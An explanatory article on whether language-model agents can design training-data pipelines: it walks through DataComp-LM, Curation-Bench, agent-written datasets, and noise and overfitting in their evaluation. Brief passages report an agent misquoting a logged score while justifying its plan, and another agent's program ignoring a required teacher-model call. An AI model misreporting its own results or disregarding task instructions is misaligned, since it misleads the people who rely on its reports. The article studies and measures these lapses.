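# Can language models design training-data pipelines on their own, and what would that mean for automating AI research?

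## What is a training-data pipeline, and what counts as designing one autonomously?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and it gets nearly all of its abilities from examples. A training-data pipeline is the series of steps that turns raw sources into those examples: collecting, filtering, removing duplicates, mixing, generating and checking. The sources used to be mostly web pages, books and code written by people, but they increasingly include text that other models have written for training.

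People have so far designed these pipelines by trial and error. Someone proposes a rule for choosing or making data, trains a model on the result, looks at the test scores and changes the rule. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, describe this process as one of the most labour-intensive parts of AI development. Theirs is one of several groups that have begun to give the work to agents, which are language models that use tools such as a terminal to work towards a goal over many steps.

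Small choices in a pipeline can substantially affect how well the trained model performs. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) on equal amounts of text and changed only the details of one filter. The models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects, ranged from 35% to 44%.

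### How a model learns from data

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and training adjusts its parameters so that it gradually gets better at predicting the next token. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but poor at doing what a user asks.

Post-training is all the training after pretraining, done to make the model useful or better at chosen tasks. It needs far less data and computing time, so most experiments with agents focus on it.

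Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest kind of post-training. Each example pairs an input with the output the model should give, and the model learns to predict the output. The calculations are the same as in pretraining, and only the examples differ.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of parameters trained during fine-tuning. It keeps each of the model's original weight matrices W fixed and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million.

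In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at a task, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The scorer can be a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer or a completed task is correct. The data for this stage are therefore tasks with a way to score attempts, and example answers for the model to imitate are not required.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released an open model together with the data for every stage of its training. Each stage had its own data, so a single model depends on several pipelines. Their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 H100 chips, with about 47 days spent on pretraining and its follow-ups on smaller, more selective data, and nine on post-training. They estimated the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour.

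### One web page and one maths problem

Suppose a forum post explaining why the sky is blue is stored in Common Crawl, the public web archive from which Li and colleagues drew a pool of 240 trillion tokens. The post is in HTML, mixed with menus and advertisements, so somebody first has to choose a program to extract the text. Li and colleagues compared three options by training a small model on the output of each and averaging its scores on 22 tests, where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. The models trained on text from two specialised extractors scored 24.1 and 24.5, while the one trained on the archive's own extracted text scored 20.7. They chose the extractor that led to 24.1 because it ran eight times faster than the other specialised one.

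Hand-written rules then filter out spam and other junk. Someone has to choose the rules and their cut-offs; Li and colleagues took theirs from RefinedWeb, an earlier dataset. The next step is to remove copies, which requires deciding how alike two texts must be to count as copies and which algorithm should find them. Li and colleagues tried two algorithms that scored within 0.2 points of each other, so they chose the one that handles very large collections better.

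The quality filter made more difference. A small classifier scores every page after training on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random web pages. People choose the good examples, and their choice affects the result. The model trained on the surviving pages scored 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia, and 41.0 when they came from explanatory posts on a Reddit forum and a collection of instructions and answers. The cut-off also matters. The 41.0 came from keeping the best 10% of pages, and keeping 20% lowered the score to 38.7.

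Next, somebody chooses the mix of sources. Developers often add Wikipedia, books and code to their web text. Doing so raised the score by 2.2 points for C4, an older web collection, but lowered it by 1.2 points for Li and colleagues' own, better filtered collection. The last decision is how to handle contamination, meaning test questions or answers that have got into the training data. Li and colleagues deleted the passages that matched questions from two of their tests and trained again. The MMLU score rose from 51.8 to 52.7, so leaked questions do not explain their results.

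Most of this had to be settled by experiment. Li and colleagues found that human quality ratings were of little use for picking out documents that help a model. In one of their smaller trials, asking a language model whether a document was helpful also worked less well (28.6) than the simple classifier (30.2).

A generated example goes through fewer steps. *DataFlow* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a recipe for mathematical reasoning data that starts from NuminaMath, an existing collection of problems. OpenAI's model o4-mini writes variations on these problems. Given a problem about how many divisors 360 has, for example, it might write one about how many of those divisors are multiples of 12. A checking module then discards problems that are wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent, such as one about finding the largest divisor of 360 that is a multiple of 7, since no such divisor exists.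 The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 writes a step-by-step solution to each remaining problem, and the problem and solution together make one example for supervised fine-tuning.

People chose the seed collection, both models, the prompts, the checks and the number of examples. They also decided not to check the seed problems, because they considered NuminaMath already clean, and none of the three stages checks R1's answers. Two passes over 10,000 such examples still raised the average of the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on eight maths tests from 47.0 to 55.7. But equal amounts of data from two rival collections raised it to 54.0 and 54.2, so most of the gain does not depend on this particular design.

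### From Self-Instruct to DataComp

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) describes an early recipe of this kind. The researchers wrote 175 tasks by hand and showed GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, eight instructions at a time, six written by people and two that GPT-3 had generated earlier. GPT-3 then wrote new instructions, with inputs and answers for them. The researchers added a new instruction to the pool only if its overlap in wording with every existing one was below 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. For classification tasks, GPT-3 tended to write inputs that all had the same answer, so the researchers made it pick the answer before writing the input.

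The procedure produced 52,445 instructions. One of the researchers reviewed a sample of 200 examples and judged 54% valid in every part. Training on the data still raised GPT-3's score on a test of unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an OpenAI model trained on human annotations. GPT-3 wrote the data, but people designed the procedure, found the fault in it and fixed it.

Researchers who proposed a new dataset often changed the model or training method as well, so nobody could tell which change had helped. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) held the training code and computing budget constant so that participants competed on data alone. Participants worked from a pool of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs and were ranked on 38 tests. The paper's own best selection brought an image-recognition model to 79.2% on the standard ImageNet test, 3.7 points above OpenAI's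 original model with the same computing budget. DataComp-LM applied the method to language models, with 53 tests and five sizes of training run.

Participants in either contest submit a finished policy or dataset. Kang and colleagues object that this leaves out how somebody found the policy and what made them revise it. An agent would have to take over that search.

### The search, and why it is hard

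With training held fixed, designing a pipeline becomes an optimisation problem. Let P be a data policy, meaning an executable rule or program that decides which examples go into the training set, or how to make them. Let M0 be the target model before training. The designer wants

P* = argmax over P of Score(Train(M0, P(sources))), subject to |P(sources)| ≤ B,

where B is the largest number of examples allowed. Kang and colleagues state the problem in essentially this form. Luo, Ru and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Autonomous Agentic Data Engineering for Model Specialization*, use a variant in which P is a program that calls a teacher model, a fixed second model that writes the text of the examples. Their budget also limits the calls to the teacher (50,000) and the length of a run (12 hours).

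Measuring how good the policy P is requires training a model on the data it produces. A single run takes between 26 and 7,300 hours on an H100 in DataComp-LM, and between 4 and 40,000 hours on the older A100 in DataComp. Even with the small target model that Yujie Luo and colleagues use, one round of making data, training and testing takes one to two hours, so an agent can complete a dozen rounds at most.

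Researchers usually try policies on small models first. Li and colleagues compared ten policies at several model sizes. The scores of 400-million-parameter models had a correlation of 0.84 with those of 7-billion-parameter models, and at 2.8 billion parameters the correlation was 0.98. Small trials are therefore informative, though the smallest will sometimes favour the wrong policy. They also fail on some subjects, because small models answer many maths and coding questions no better than chance. For this reason, Ettinger and colleagues measured how much probability a small model gave to the correct answer, whether or not it would have produced that answer.

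The same policy can also score differently by chance. Kang and colleagues picked 10,000 examples at random from a pool of 665,000, trained a model that handles images and text on them, and repeated this ten times. The scores ranged from 31.5 to 32.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Two published selection methods designed by people reached 33.2 and 33.3 in the same setting, so chance variation is a fair fraction of the gains designers compete for. If the noise is roughly normal, someone who tries ten equally good policies and reports the best score will, on average, overstate the true value by almost half a point.

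A careful study therefore separates the feedback test, whose scores the agent sees while it revises the data, from a held-out test that it never sees. Luo and colleagues put a quarter of their questions in the feedback test and the rest in the held-out test. Kang and colleagues report as their main result the best score of a session on the same tests that guided the agent, so luck can inflate their result more.

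### Four degrees of autonomy

In the studies described here, "autonomous" means that nobody steps in to revise the work between start and finish. People still choose the target model, the tests and the budget. Even within this definition, the term covers four quite different arrangements.

In the first case, a model is one component of a recipe designed by people, as in Self-Instruct and the maths recipe with o4-mini and R1. Such experiments can show whether model-written text is good enough to train on, but not whether models can design a pipeline, because people did all the design.

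In the second, an agent assembles a pipeline, mostly from ready-made parts. DataFlow is both a collection of recipes and a system for doing this. It contains nearly 200 operators, which are small programs that generate, score, filter or clean text. Each reads some columns of a shared table and writes its results back. A user describes the desired data in ordinary language. A team of agents then splits the request into steps, finds an operator for each, writes code where none fits, and joins the operators into a graph. The agents run the graph on a sample and repair it until it executes.

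Liang and colleagues tested these agents on 18 requests, some explicit and some vague, and had a language model grade the pipelines from 0 to 1. The pipelines averaged 0.80 when graded against a written specification and 0.49 against reference code. For the vaguest requests, the averages were 0.60 and 0.23. The researchers suggest that vague requests often lead to plausible pipelines that merely differ from the reference. That may well be right, but the test involved no training, so it doesn't show whether those alternatives are any good.

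*DataEvolver* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a loop. The system runs a draft pipeline on a sample, compares the output with 20 good examples, and revises the pipeline until the output matches the examples in quality. Models trained on its data did about 2% better on average than models trained on DataFlow's. However, somebody had to supply the examples. Work at this degree of autonomy can show whether an agent can turn a description of good data into a pipeline that runs, but it relies on somebody already knowing what good data look like.

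An agent at the third degree has to find that out by running the whole data loop while the training stays fixed, as in the formula above. In Kang and colleagues' set-up, the agent gets a terminal, the pool of examples, a starter script that selects at random, and commands for checking, training and testing. It can rewrite the script freely but can't change the training recipe or the tests, and an automatic audit rejects any dataset that overlaps with the test questions. Luo and colleagues' agents write the program that makes the data. Because only the data vary, an increase in the held-out score that exceeds the noise is evidence that the agent has found a better data policy.

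Finally, an agent can control both the data and the training, as in the benchmark PostTrainBench, where it receives a base model and a limited amount of computing time. The maximum now runs over Train as well as P, so the agent can change the learning rate or the training method, or even use existing data and work only on the training. This setup is the closest to a researcher's actual job, and it is the one to use for testing whether an agent can produce a better model by any permitted means. It is a poor test of whether the agent is good with data, because a higher score may come entirely from changes to the training.

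## Can agents choose good training data from an existing pool?

The simplest job in the data loop is picking examples from an existing pool. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Curation-Bench, a benchmark Kang and colleagues built to study it. The training is fixed, so the agent's score depends on which examples it picks.

### Ten thousand examples out of 665,000

The target model in the main experiment is LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that answers questions about images. The pool holds 665,298 examples from six sources. More than half use photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Most of the rest are questions about other photographs or about text in images, such as book covers, and 40,688 are conversations without an image.

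The agent selects 10,000 examples. The benchmark's software trains the model on them once and runs eight tests of skills such as reading text in pictures and solving maths problems with diagrams. The agent sees the score on each test and the average, on a scale from 0 to 100, and then revises its selection. A session has ten rounds, and its result is the best average. Kang and colleagues ran three sessions per agent. Each agent was a model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools and instructions.

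| Who or what chose the 10,000 examples | Average score | Share of full-data gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base model, no training) | 28.8 | 0% |
| Chance, mean of ten draws | 31.9 | 37% |
| D4 | 32.0 | 39% |
| DSIR | 32.5 | 45% |
| Chance, best of ten draws | 32.5 | 45% |
| Kimi K2.5 in OpenHands | 32.8 | 48% |
| ARDS | 33.2 | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B in OpenHands | 33.2 | 53% |
| ICONS | 33.3 | 54% |
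| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 33.3 | 54% |
| LESS | 33.6 | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 33.7 | 59% |
| Nobody (training on all 665,298) | 37.1 | 100% |

The last column shows each gain as a percentage of the gain from training on the whole pool. Training on everything raises the score from 28.8 to 37.1, a gain of 8.3 points. Opus 4.7's selections raised it to 33.7, a gain of 4.9 points, which is 59% of the full gain from 1.5% of the examples. The 59% is less impressive than it sounds, because a random selection of the same size already achieves 37%.

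The five named methods that don't use an agent are published and were designed by people to select data. LESS estimates how much each example would improve the model on the target tests. DSIR selects text whose word patterns resemble those of the tests. D4 removes examples that are too similar to others, without considering the tests. ICONS and ARDS were made for data that combine images and text.

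The comparison favours the agents in two ways. An agent's result is the best of ten attempts, so the fair random baseline is 32.5, not 31.9. For ICONS and ARDS, Kang and colleagues drew 10,000 examples at random from larger selections that the methods' creators had released, so those scores may understate the methods. LESS, the best comparison, scored 33.6 as a plain average of three runs and uses about as much computing as ten rounds with an agent. Opus 4.7 therefore roughly matches a good human-designed method, but there is little reason to think it does better. Its practical advantage is that nobody had to adapt a method to the new task by hand.

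### What the agent changed in ten rounds

Kang and colleagues published one of Claude Code's sessions step by step. Random selection scored 32.38. The agent first balanced the sources, added more examples about text in images and dropped the text-only conversations, raising the score to 33.06. It then tried favoring long answers (32.88) and restoring 500 of the text-only conversations (32.06), but undid both changes.

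From the fourth round on, the agent only adjusted how many examples came from each source. Taking 2,000 from each of the five image sources gave a score of 33.23. Taking 2,500 from COCO and 1,875 from each of the others gave 33.63, but taking 3,000 from COCO gave 32.95. The last two improvements, to 33.70 and 33.74, came from moving a few hundred examples between sources.

Those last gains, 0.07 and 0.04 points, are far too small to distinguish from chance. In a session with Codex, the agent repeated one of its policies with a different random seed, which changed only the draw of examples, and the score fell from 33.27 to 32.40. A similar repeat in another Claude Code session lowered the score from 33.12 to 32.32. An agent that keeps whichever policy scores highest in a single run will often keep one that scored well by chance.

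The agents ran experiments very reliably, and of more than 500 rounds, fewer than ten crashed for reasons other than outside incidents. They were much weaker at choosing what to try. Kang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label each round by whether it tried a new kind of policy, rested on concrete evidence, improved the score, or was a shallow adjustment. On average, 27% of Claude Code's rounds tried a new kind of policy and 47% were shallow adjustments. The Codex session above spent three of its ten rounds on new seeds. Kang and colleagues call this an "execution-research gap", meaning that the agents can run the experiments but mostly tune the first workable idea.

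### Four ways of instructing the agent

The gap might exist because the agents don't know other methods, or because they know them but don't use them. Kang and colleagues tested this with four sets of added instructions.

The agent could use or ignore "data strategies", a list of eight kinds of policy such as removing duplicates or scoring difficulty, and "research papers", a set of short summaries of published methods. It had to follow the other two. Under "self-research", it had to write down an observation, a hypothesis, the expected effect and a minimal change before each round, and cite evidence from earlier results. Under "adapt papers", it had to choose a published method each time, explain why it applied and turn it into working code. It also had to try every other category of method before repeating one.

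| Instructions (Claude Code, Opus 4.7) | Mean of sessions | Best session | New kind of policy | Based on evidence | Shallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 33.7 | 34.0 | 27% | 57% | 47% |
| Data strategies (optional) | 33.8 | 34.0 | 43% | 51% | 46% |
| Research papers (optional) | 33.6 | 33.7 | 38% | 70% | 37% |
| Self-research (binding) | 32.9 | 33.3 | 34% | 91% | 9% |
| Adapt papers (binding) | 34.0 | 34.9 | 67% | 100% | 0% |

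The optional lists changed the agent's plans more than its actions. It would mention clustering or difficulty scoring and then change the source quotas again, so a lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle. In the published session with the research summaries, the agent's best policy took 8,000 examples in proportions the agent had already tried. Kang and colleagues think this is sensible behaviour in a short session. A small change to a policy that works may well bring a small gain, while a new method takes a lot of coding and may fail.

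Self-research almost eliminated shallow steps, yet the mean score fell by 0.8 points. Kang and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but one of the agent's notes suggests an explanation. The agent proposed moving 200 examples from the book-cover questions to COCO and predicted a gain of 0.1 to 0.3 points, less than the effect of changing the random seed. It supported the idea with a detailed theory of why one test's score had dropped in earlier rounds, and it misquoted one of those scores as 26.0 when the log had 28.7. Requiring evidence and minimal changes can lead an agent to explain noise, and it also keeps the agent close to what it has already tried.

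Adapting papers did lead the agent to different approaches, but its three sessions scored anywhere from 32.6, barely above the best random draw, to 34.9. Their mean of 34.0 is only 0.3 points above that of the sessions without added instructions, a difference well within chance with three sessions per condition. Codex's scores followed the same order, with 33.0 under self-research, 33.5 without added instructions and 34.3 when adapting papers.

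### How the winning policy works

In the session that reached 34.9, the agent's first five attempts all scored below that session's random baseline of 32.19. For these attempts, it adapted methods for removing duplicates, clustering questions and having a model grade quality. Under looser instructions, it would probably have gone back to adjusting quotas. In the sixth round, it tried a method based on EL2N, a score that Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite introduced in 2021 to find the examples that matter most in training.

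EL2N stands for "error L2-norm". For one prediction, let p be the list of probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, and let y be the matching list with 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The score is the length of the vector p − y, averaged over several models early in their training. It is near zero when the model is confidently right. With the usual training loss, p − y is also the gradient at the network's output, which training uses to adjust the parameters. A high score therefore means the example would change the model a lot.

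The agent used a cheaper substitute that needs no training. It ran the base model over 50,000 candidates and computed the loss of each,

loss = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T),

where T is the number of tokens and pₜ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token with probability 0.9 adds 0.1 to the sum, and one with probability 0.05 adds 3.0. Low-loss examples contain what the model can already predict, so training on them wastes places in a small budget. The agent kept the 10,000 examples with the highest loss and scored 33.71.

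However, garbled or wrong answers are also hard to predict. Compared with random selection, the new policy lowered the scores for open-ended answers (from 35.9 to 32.7) and for reading text in images (from 292 to 279 out of 1,000). The agent suspected that noisy examples were the cause. It first tried selecting examples of medium difficulty, but this scored 31.99, no better than random selection, so the benefit seems to come from the harder examples.

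Two rounds later, it separated the loss on the answer from the loss on the whole text. It discarded the 5% of examples with the highest answer loss, then again chose the examples with the highest total loss from the rest. This filter removes most examples with incoherent answers but keeps those with difficult questions and coherent answers. The average score rose to 34.86, with scores of 40.4 on open-ended answers and 290 on text reading, much as the noise explanation predicts.

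That is higher than ICONS and ARDS scored with 100,000 examples (34.5 and 34.1). Kang and colleagues say the agent composed the policy "without human design input". This is true of the combination, but people had invented the main ingredient and written the rule that made the agent look for it. The 34.9 score also comes from a single training run. Three closely related policies, one of which included the same noise filter, scored between 33.70 and 33.72. The evidence that high-loss selection helps here is therefore fairly good, but the winning policy might well score below 34.9 if the run were repeated.

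### Other models, rewriting and longer searches

The advantage over random selection shrinks as the agent selects more examples. Codex's selections beat the average random draw by 1.4 points at 10,000 examples, 0.7 at 20,000 and 0.6 at 50,000. Claude Code's advantage was only 0.4 points in each of three further tests, two on newer target models and one on a different pool. Picking the best of ten random draws would have gained about as much in the main experiment, so these tests are weak evidence that the agent selects data well.

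A small pretraining test gave a much clearer result. Claude Code filtered 8.8 million image-caption pairs from DataComp to train a CLIP model from scratch, which learns to match images with captions. The average score over 38 tasks was 0.134 with the whole pool, 0.147 with DataComp's best baseline, and 0.166 with Claude Code's filter. The baseline keeps the 30% of pairs that an existing CLIP model scores as the best matches. Claude Code's lead of 0.019 over the baseline is several times the variation between runs (0.003 to 0.004), so it is unlikely to be luck.

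Kang and colleagues also let the agent use a second model to rewrite the examples it chose. The agent had to read wrong answers from the tests, name a type of failure and rewrite related training examples without copying test questions. After ten rounds, the score was 33.4 with the small Qwen3.5-2B as the rewriter and 34.1 with the larger Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 32.6 for a fixed rewriting template. With Qwen3.5-9B, it reached 34.7 after 20 rounds. Some of this gain may be knowledge passed on from the rewriting model, since the ten-round gain over the template was almost twice as large with the larger model.

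Longer sessions also helped. Without added instructions, the average result kept rising from 10 rounds to 50, and Kang and colleagues conclude that more search can partly replace more data. But chance alone would add about 0.2 points, since the best of 50 tries tends to beat the best of 10.

The benchmark can't separate the two effects, because the tests that guide the agent also decide its final score. Nearly all the results are for models that handle images, and there were few sessions per condition. Opus 4.7 judged whether steps were shallow or well-founded, and it was also the model that ran Claude Code.

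### Selection judged on unseen tests

*Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, 2026) kept separate tests that the agents never saw. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, chose 384 of 3,840 worked solutions for fine-tuning the text model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For mathematics, the feedback test was the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem competition. The main measure was the share of problems the fine-tuned model solved at least once in 32 attempts, which was 43% (13 problems) with random selection and 57% (17 problems) with the agents' best policy.

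The gain carried over to the unseen tests. Averaged over four of them, the share of problems solved at least once rose from 59.7% to 65.6%, while the share of correct attempts rose less, from 43.6% to 45.3%. For coding, the agents' best policy raised the share of problems solved at least once from 32.4% to 35.1%.

The policies also went beyond quotas. In the coding task, the agents tried favoring shorter solutions, which failed. They then distinguished length from repetition, and replaced very repetitive solutions with less repetitive ones of similar length. This is closer to research than most of what Kang and colleagues saw, but the set-up also required more of the agents, who had to state in every plan a hypothesis and the results that would count against it.

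The separate tests also revealed a problem that Curation-Bench would have missed. In the runs with three parallel lines of research, the average feedback score in mathematics rose from 47.8% to 54.4% late in the search, while the score on the unseen 2025 AIME fell from its peak of 46.7% to 41.1%. This pattern would be expected if the agents had begun to overfit the feedback test, although the drop is less than two problems out of 30 and the final score was still above the 33.3% for random selection.

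*CurateEvo* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) went further and let GPT-5.4 filter, repair and extend the data. The pool contained recorded sessions of other agents using tools, and the target model was the small Qwen3-4B. In each of three rounds, GPT-5.4 read the target model's failed attempts at practice tasks and rewrote the program that curated the data. The final program cut long sessions into short segments around single decisions. It kept segments for training if they taught general habits, such as recovering from an error, and moved facts about particular tools into a memory that the trained model could consult while working.

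On three unseen tests of tool use, the trained model beat the best earlier result on each by an average of 3.2 points with human-annotated sessions and 2.7 with raw logs from real users. Most of that lead came from the memory rather than the training data. When Wang and colleagues removed the memory, the margins fell to about +0.4 and −0.5 points. The curated data still did better on average than any single earlier method, including some with a target model twice the size.

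### Text for pretraining

Evidence that agents can select text for pretraining is limited. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote a total of 1,200 programs to select documents from ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token collection that its makers had already filtered carefully. Each program had to choose about 2.6% of the documents, using features such as length, variety of wording and perplexity (how hard a text is for a reference model to predict). A trial model with 125 million parameters was then trained on a sample of each selection.

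Meng and colleagues then trained larger models on the two best selections. They measured how many bits a model needs per byte of unseen text, where lower is better. At 125 million parameters, the better selection scored 0.9475 and random selection 0.9484, a difference of 0.1%. At 1.3 billion parameters, random selection scored slightly better, 0.7055 against 0.7064. Both the agents' programs and random selection beat several human-designed filters. However, this measure favors random selection, because the unseen text came from the same collection. On 22 ordinary language tasks, the agents' selections often scored higher, but none of the gains was statistically significant.

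The best programs selected text with low perplexity, whereas the winning policy in Curation-Bench selected examples with high loss. These results are compatible because they come from different stages of training. A small model trained from scratch can learn plenty from ordinary prose, and the least predictable web pages are often junk. A trained model limited to 10,000 more examples gains little from text it can already predict. An agent therefore can't assume that a selection rule that works at one stage will work at the other.

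In *Data Darwinism Part II*, Mi, Shan and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain from cleaning. They used a fixed loop of models with assigned roles, so no agent could choose its own approach. One model wrote instructions for cleaning academic web text, another applied them to a sample, and a third graded the results from 1 to 10. After 30 rounds for each of eight categories, cleaning with the best instructions reduced the text from 672 billion tokens to 504 billion. A model with 3 billion parameters trained on the cleaned text averaged 44.1 on 18 tests, compared with 40.2 for the uncleaned text and 42.4 for the dataset from DataComp-LM. The loop never trained a model to check its choices, so it relied on the grader's scores, which turned out to be useful here. In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) present the same gain of 3.96 points as part of a broader system, but the two teams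 overlap, so this isn't independent confirmation.

Part of the work doesn't need an agent. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a tool that trains many small models on different mixtures of sources, fits a regression that predicts test scores from the mixture, and searches for the mixture with the best predicted scores. This method brought large gains in coding and mathematics and modest losses on several common-sense tests. Meng and colleagues tried a similar method, RegMix, on ClimbMix, where it did worse than random selection on unseen text at every model size. The makers of ClimbMix had already tuned its mixture, which probably left little room for a regression or an agent to improve it.

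## Can agents write a whole training set from a task description?

Selecting examples only works if somebody has already collected suitable ones. For a specialised task there may be none, so an agent has to write them from a description of the task. Luo and colleagues ran the most direct test of this in May 2026, using six models as agents. The newest was OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

### From a description to 2,000 examples

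The target model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the experiment had three tasks. The science task used SciBench, a set of university problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry with numerical answers. In the code task, the model had to predict what a program would output. The finance task involved calculations about topics such as mortgages and share prices.

The agent received a description of the task, a sample of the required format, the training settings and a limited number of calls to a teacher model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The agent's program had to get every example from the teacher, and training used the first 2,000 valid ones. One science example is a question about the compression factor of a gas, a measure of how far the gas departs from ideal behaviour, with a step-by-step solution that gives PV/RT = 1,500/2,270 = 0.661.

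In the one-shot setting, the agent writes one plan and one program. It has up to eight attempts to produce a valid file, but it receives no feedback on how well the trained model performs.

In the iterative setting, the agent first drafts a plan and a program. If the program crashes, the agent reads the error message and debugs the code. If the program runs but produces 1,000 or fewer valid examples, the agent repairs the file or generates new data. After three failed fixes in a row, it starts a new draft. Once the file is valid, the software trains the target model on it and returns the score on a public test, along with some of the questions the model got wrong. The agent then tries to improve the data, always starting from the version with the highest public score so far.

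Each run could have up to 30 rounds, and a single attempt could use at most a tenth of the total teacher calls and a quarter of the total time. At the end, Luo and colleagues retrained the target model on the chosen dataset and tested it on the private, held-out questions.

### How much the target model improved

Luo and colleagues report relative gains, meaning the rise in accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy before training. GPT-5.2's average relative gain from scratch was 40.73% in one shot and 57.29% with iteration. Relative gains look large when the starting score is low, so the accuracies themselves are more informative. The table gives both runs in each setting.

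| Accuracy with GPT-5.2 as the agent | Science | Code | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.7% | 21.2% | 39.9% |
| One-shot, from scratch | 15.8%, 29.6% | 28.0%, 29.2% | 59.8%, 61.3% |
| Iterative, from scratch | 25.5%, 31.7% | 30.1%, 33.7% | 60.8%, 59.5% |
| One-shot, with seed questions | 30.7%, 22.3% | 32.2%, 32.2% | 46.6%, 44.2% |
| Iterative, with seed questions | 32.3%, 28.7% | 31.0%, 32.2% | 48.8%, 60.3% |

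In science, the iterative runs from scratch averaged 28.6%, up from 16.7%, a gain of 11.8 percentage points (70.58% in relative terms). Across the three subjects, one-shot data added an average of 11.3 points and iterative data added 14.3, so most of the improvement came from the first valid dataset.

The benefit of iteration also depends heavily on a single run. One of the one-shot science runs left the target model slightly worse than before training, at 15.8%, while the other reached 29.6%, above the iterative average. In finance, iteration made no difference. Iteration seems to help GPT-5.2 mainly by protecting it against a bad first draft. In longer runs of up to 48 hours, a mistake in the sixth round of the code task caused a sharp drop on both tests, and the agent went back to its best earlier version. Most of the improvement in these runs came within the first 8 to 15 rounds.

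The other five agents also all improved with iteration when working from scratch. Their average relative gains ranged from 12.5% to 33.2% in one shot and from 25.2% to 44.1% with iteration. However, the published raw scores for the one-shot runs of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro don't match the published averages, so the comparison is less reliable for those two.

The target model may have learned about the subject or picked up the teacher's way of reasoning. It may also have learned to present its answers as the scoring program expects, since all the science examples end with the same sentence and a number with three decimals. No experiment in the study separates these effects. The iterative gain in science was lower with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher (53.16%) than with the much smaller Qwen model.

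Some runs also gave the agent 1,000 seed questions without answers. Five of the six iterative agents did better on average with them, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached the highest average gain in the study, 73.26%. GPT-5.2's average fell slightly, from 57.29% to 56.01%. It did worse with the seeds in three of four finance runs, and its one-shot accuracy there dropped from about 60% to 45%. The finance seeds came from the same collection as the test questions, so the drop must come from how the agent's program used the questions or from the teacher's answers to them, not from irrelevant material.

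### Does the agent beat data built by people?

Luo and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 outperformed human-designed pipelines. They base this on a comparison in science, in which each dataset had 2,000 examples and the training was the same for all of them.

| Source of the science data | Relative gain | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with seed questions, best round | 93.19% | 32.3% |
| Human-built data | 84.95% | 31.0% |
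| GPT-5.2 from scratch, best round | 76.76% | 29.6% |
| DataFlow | 65.82% | 27.8% |

For the human-built data, the researchers selected varied examples from SciInstruct, an existing collection, and had language models rewrite them in the test's format. DataFlow serves as the example of a human-designed pipeline that needs no source data.

The agent's lead over the human-built data is small and could easily be chance. The published accuracies fit a private test of 436 questions, which would mean 141 correct answers with the agent's data and 135 with the human-built data. The agent's figures are also for its best dataset across all rounds, while the other two methods had only one dataset each. In the main experiment, GPT-5.2's two iterative runs with seeds averaged a gain of 82.23%, just below the human-built data.

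The winning agent also relied on people's work, since its seed questions came from SciInstruct. Without them, GPT-5.2's data did worse than the human-built data. The winning agent beat DataFlow by about eight questions, but DataFlow's pipeline is a general recipe that nobody had adapted to SciBench. So the agent roughly matched competent human work on one task, and a specialist given as many rounds to revise the data might well have beaten both.

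### How generated datasets go wrong

Many attempts failed before training began. On average, GPT-5.2 needed 1.5 attempts per valid dataset when working iteratively from scratch, and DeepSeek-V3.1 needed 3.7. For most of the agents, the most common error was having too few valid examples, because their programs filtered the teacher's output strictly but didn't count what was left or generate replacements. Claude Sonnet 4 instead wrote such long programs that its output was often cut off, which accounted for 53% of its errors in code and 59% in finance.

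A valid file can still contain data that harms the model trained on it. In one science run, the agent's program devoted every second batch of requests to five narrow topics, including the Coriolis deflection of a projectile and the energy needed to move a satellite between orbits. Luo and colleagues think the target model overfitted to these topics and lost broader skills. The agent's instructions at this stage were to study questions the model had failed and generate "more targeted data", so it had probably seen a few failures on these topics and treated them as representative of the whole test.

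In a code run with seed data, the agent tried to generate more examples with a pattern rule. The rule changed most of the whole numbers in each example by up to five, up or down, but it changed the question and the answer independently. For example, an arithmetic series with 5 terms, a first term of 1 and a step of 3 has a sum of 35. The rule might keep the first term, change the question to 7 terms with a step of 5, and give the answer as 33, although the correct sum is 112. The program removed duplicates but never recalculated an answer. It also made no calls to the teacher, even though the instructions required them.

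Even a successful program can fail to check its answers. One of GPT-5.2's improved science programs covers 25 topics at three levels of difficulty. It checks that every example contains a question, a unit and a final number with three decimal places, but not whether the number is right. This fits the measurements by Luo and colleagues, in which the examples became more varied over successive rounds but the quality of the answers hardly improved.

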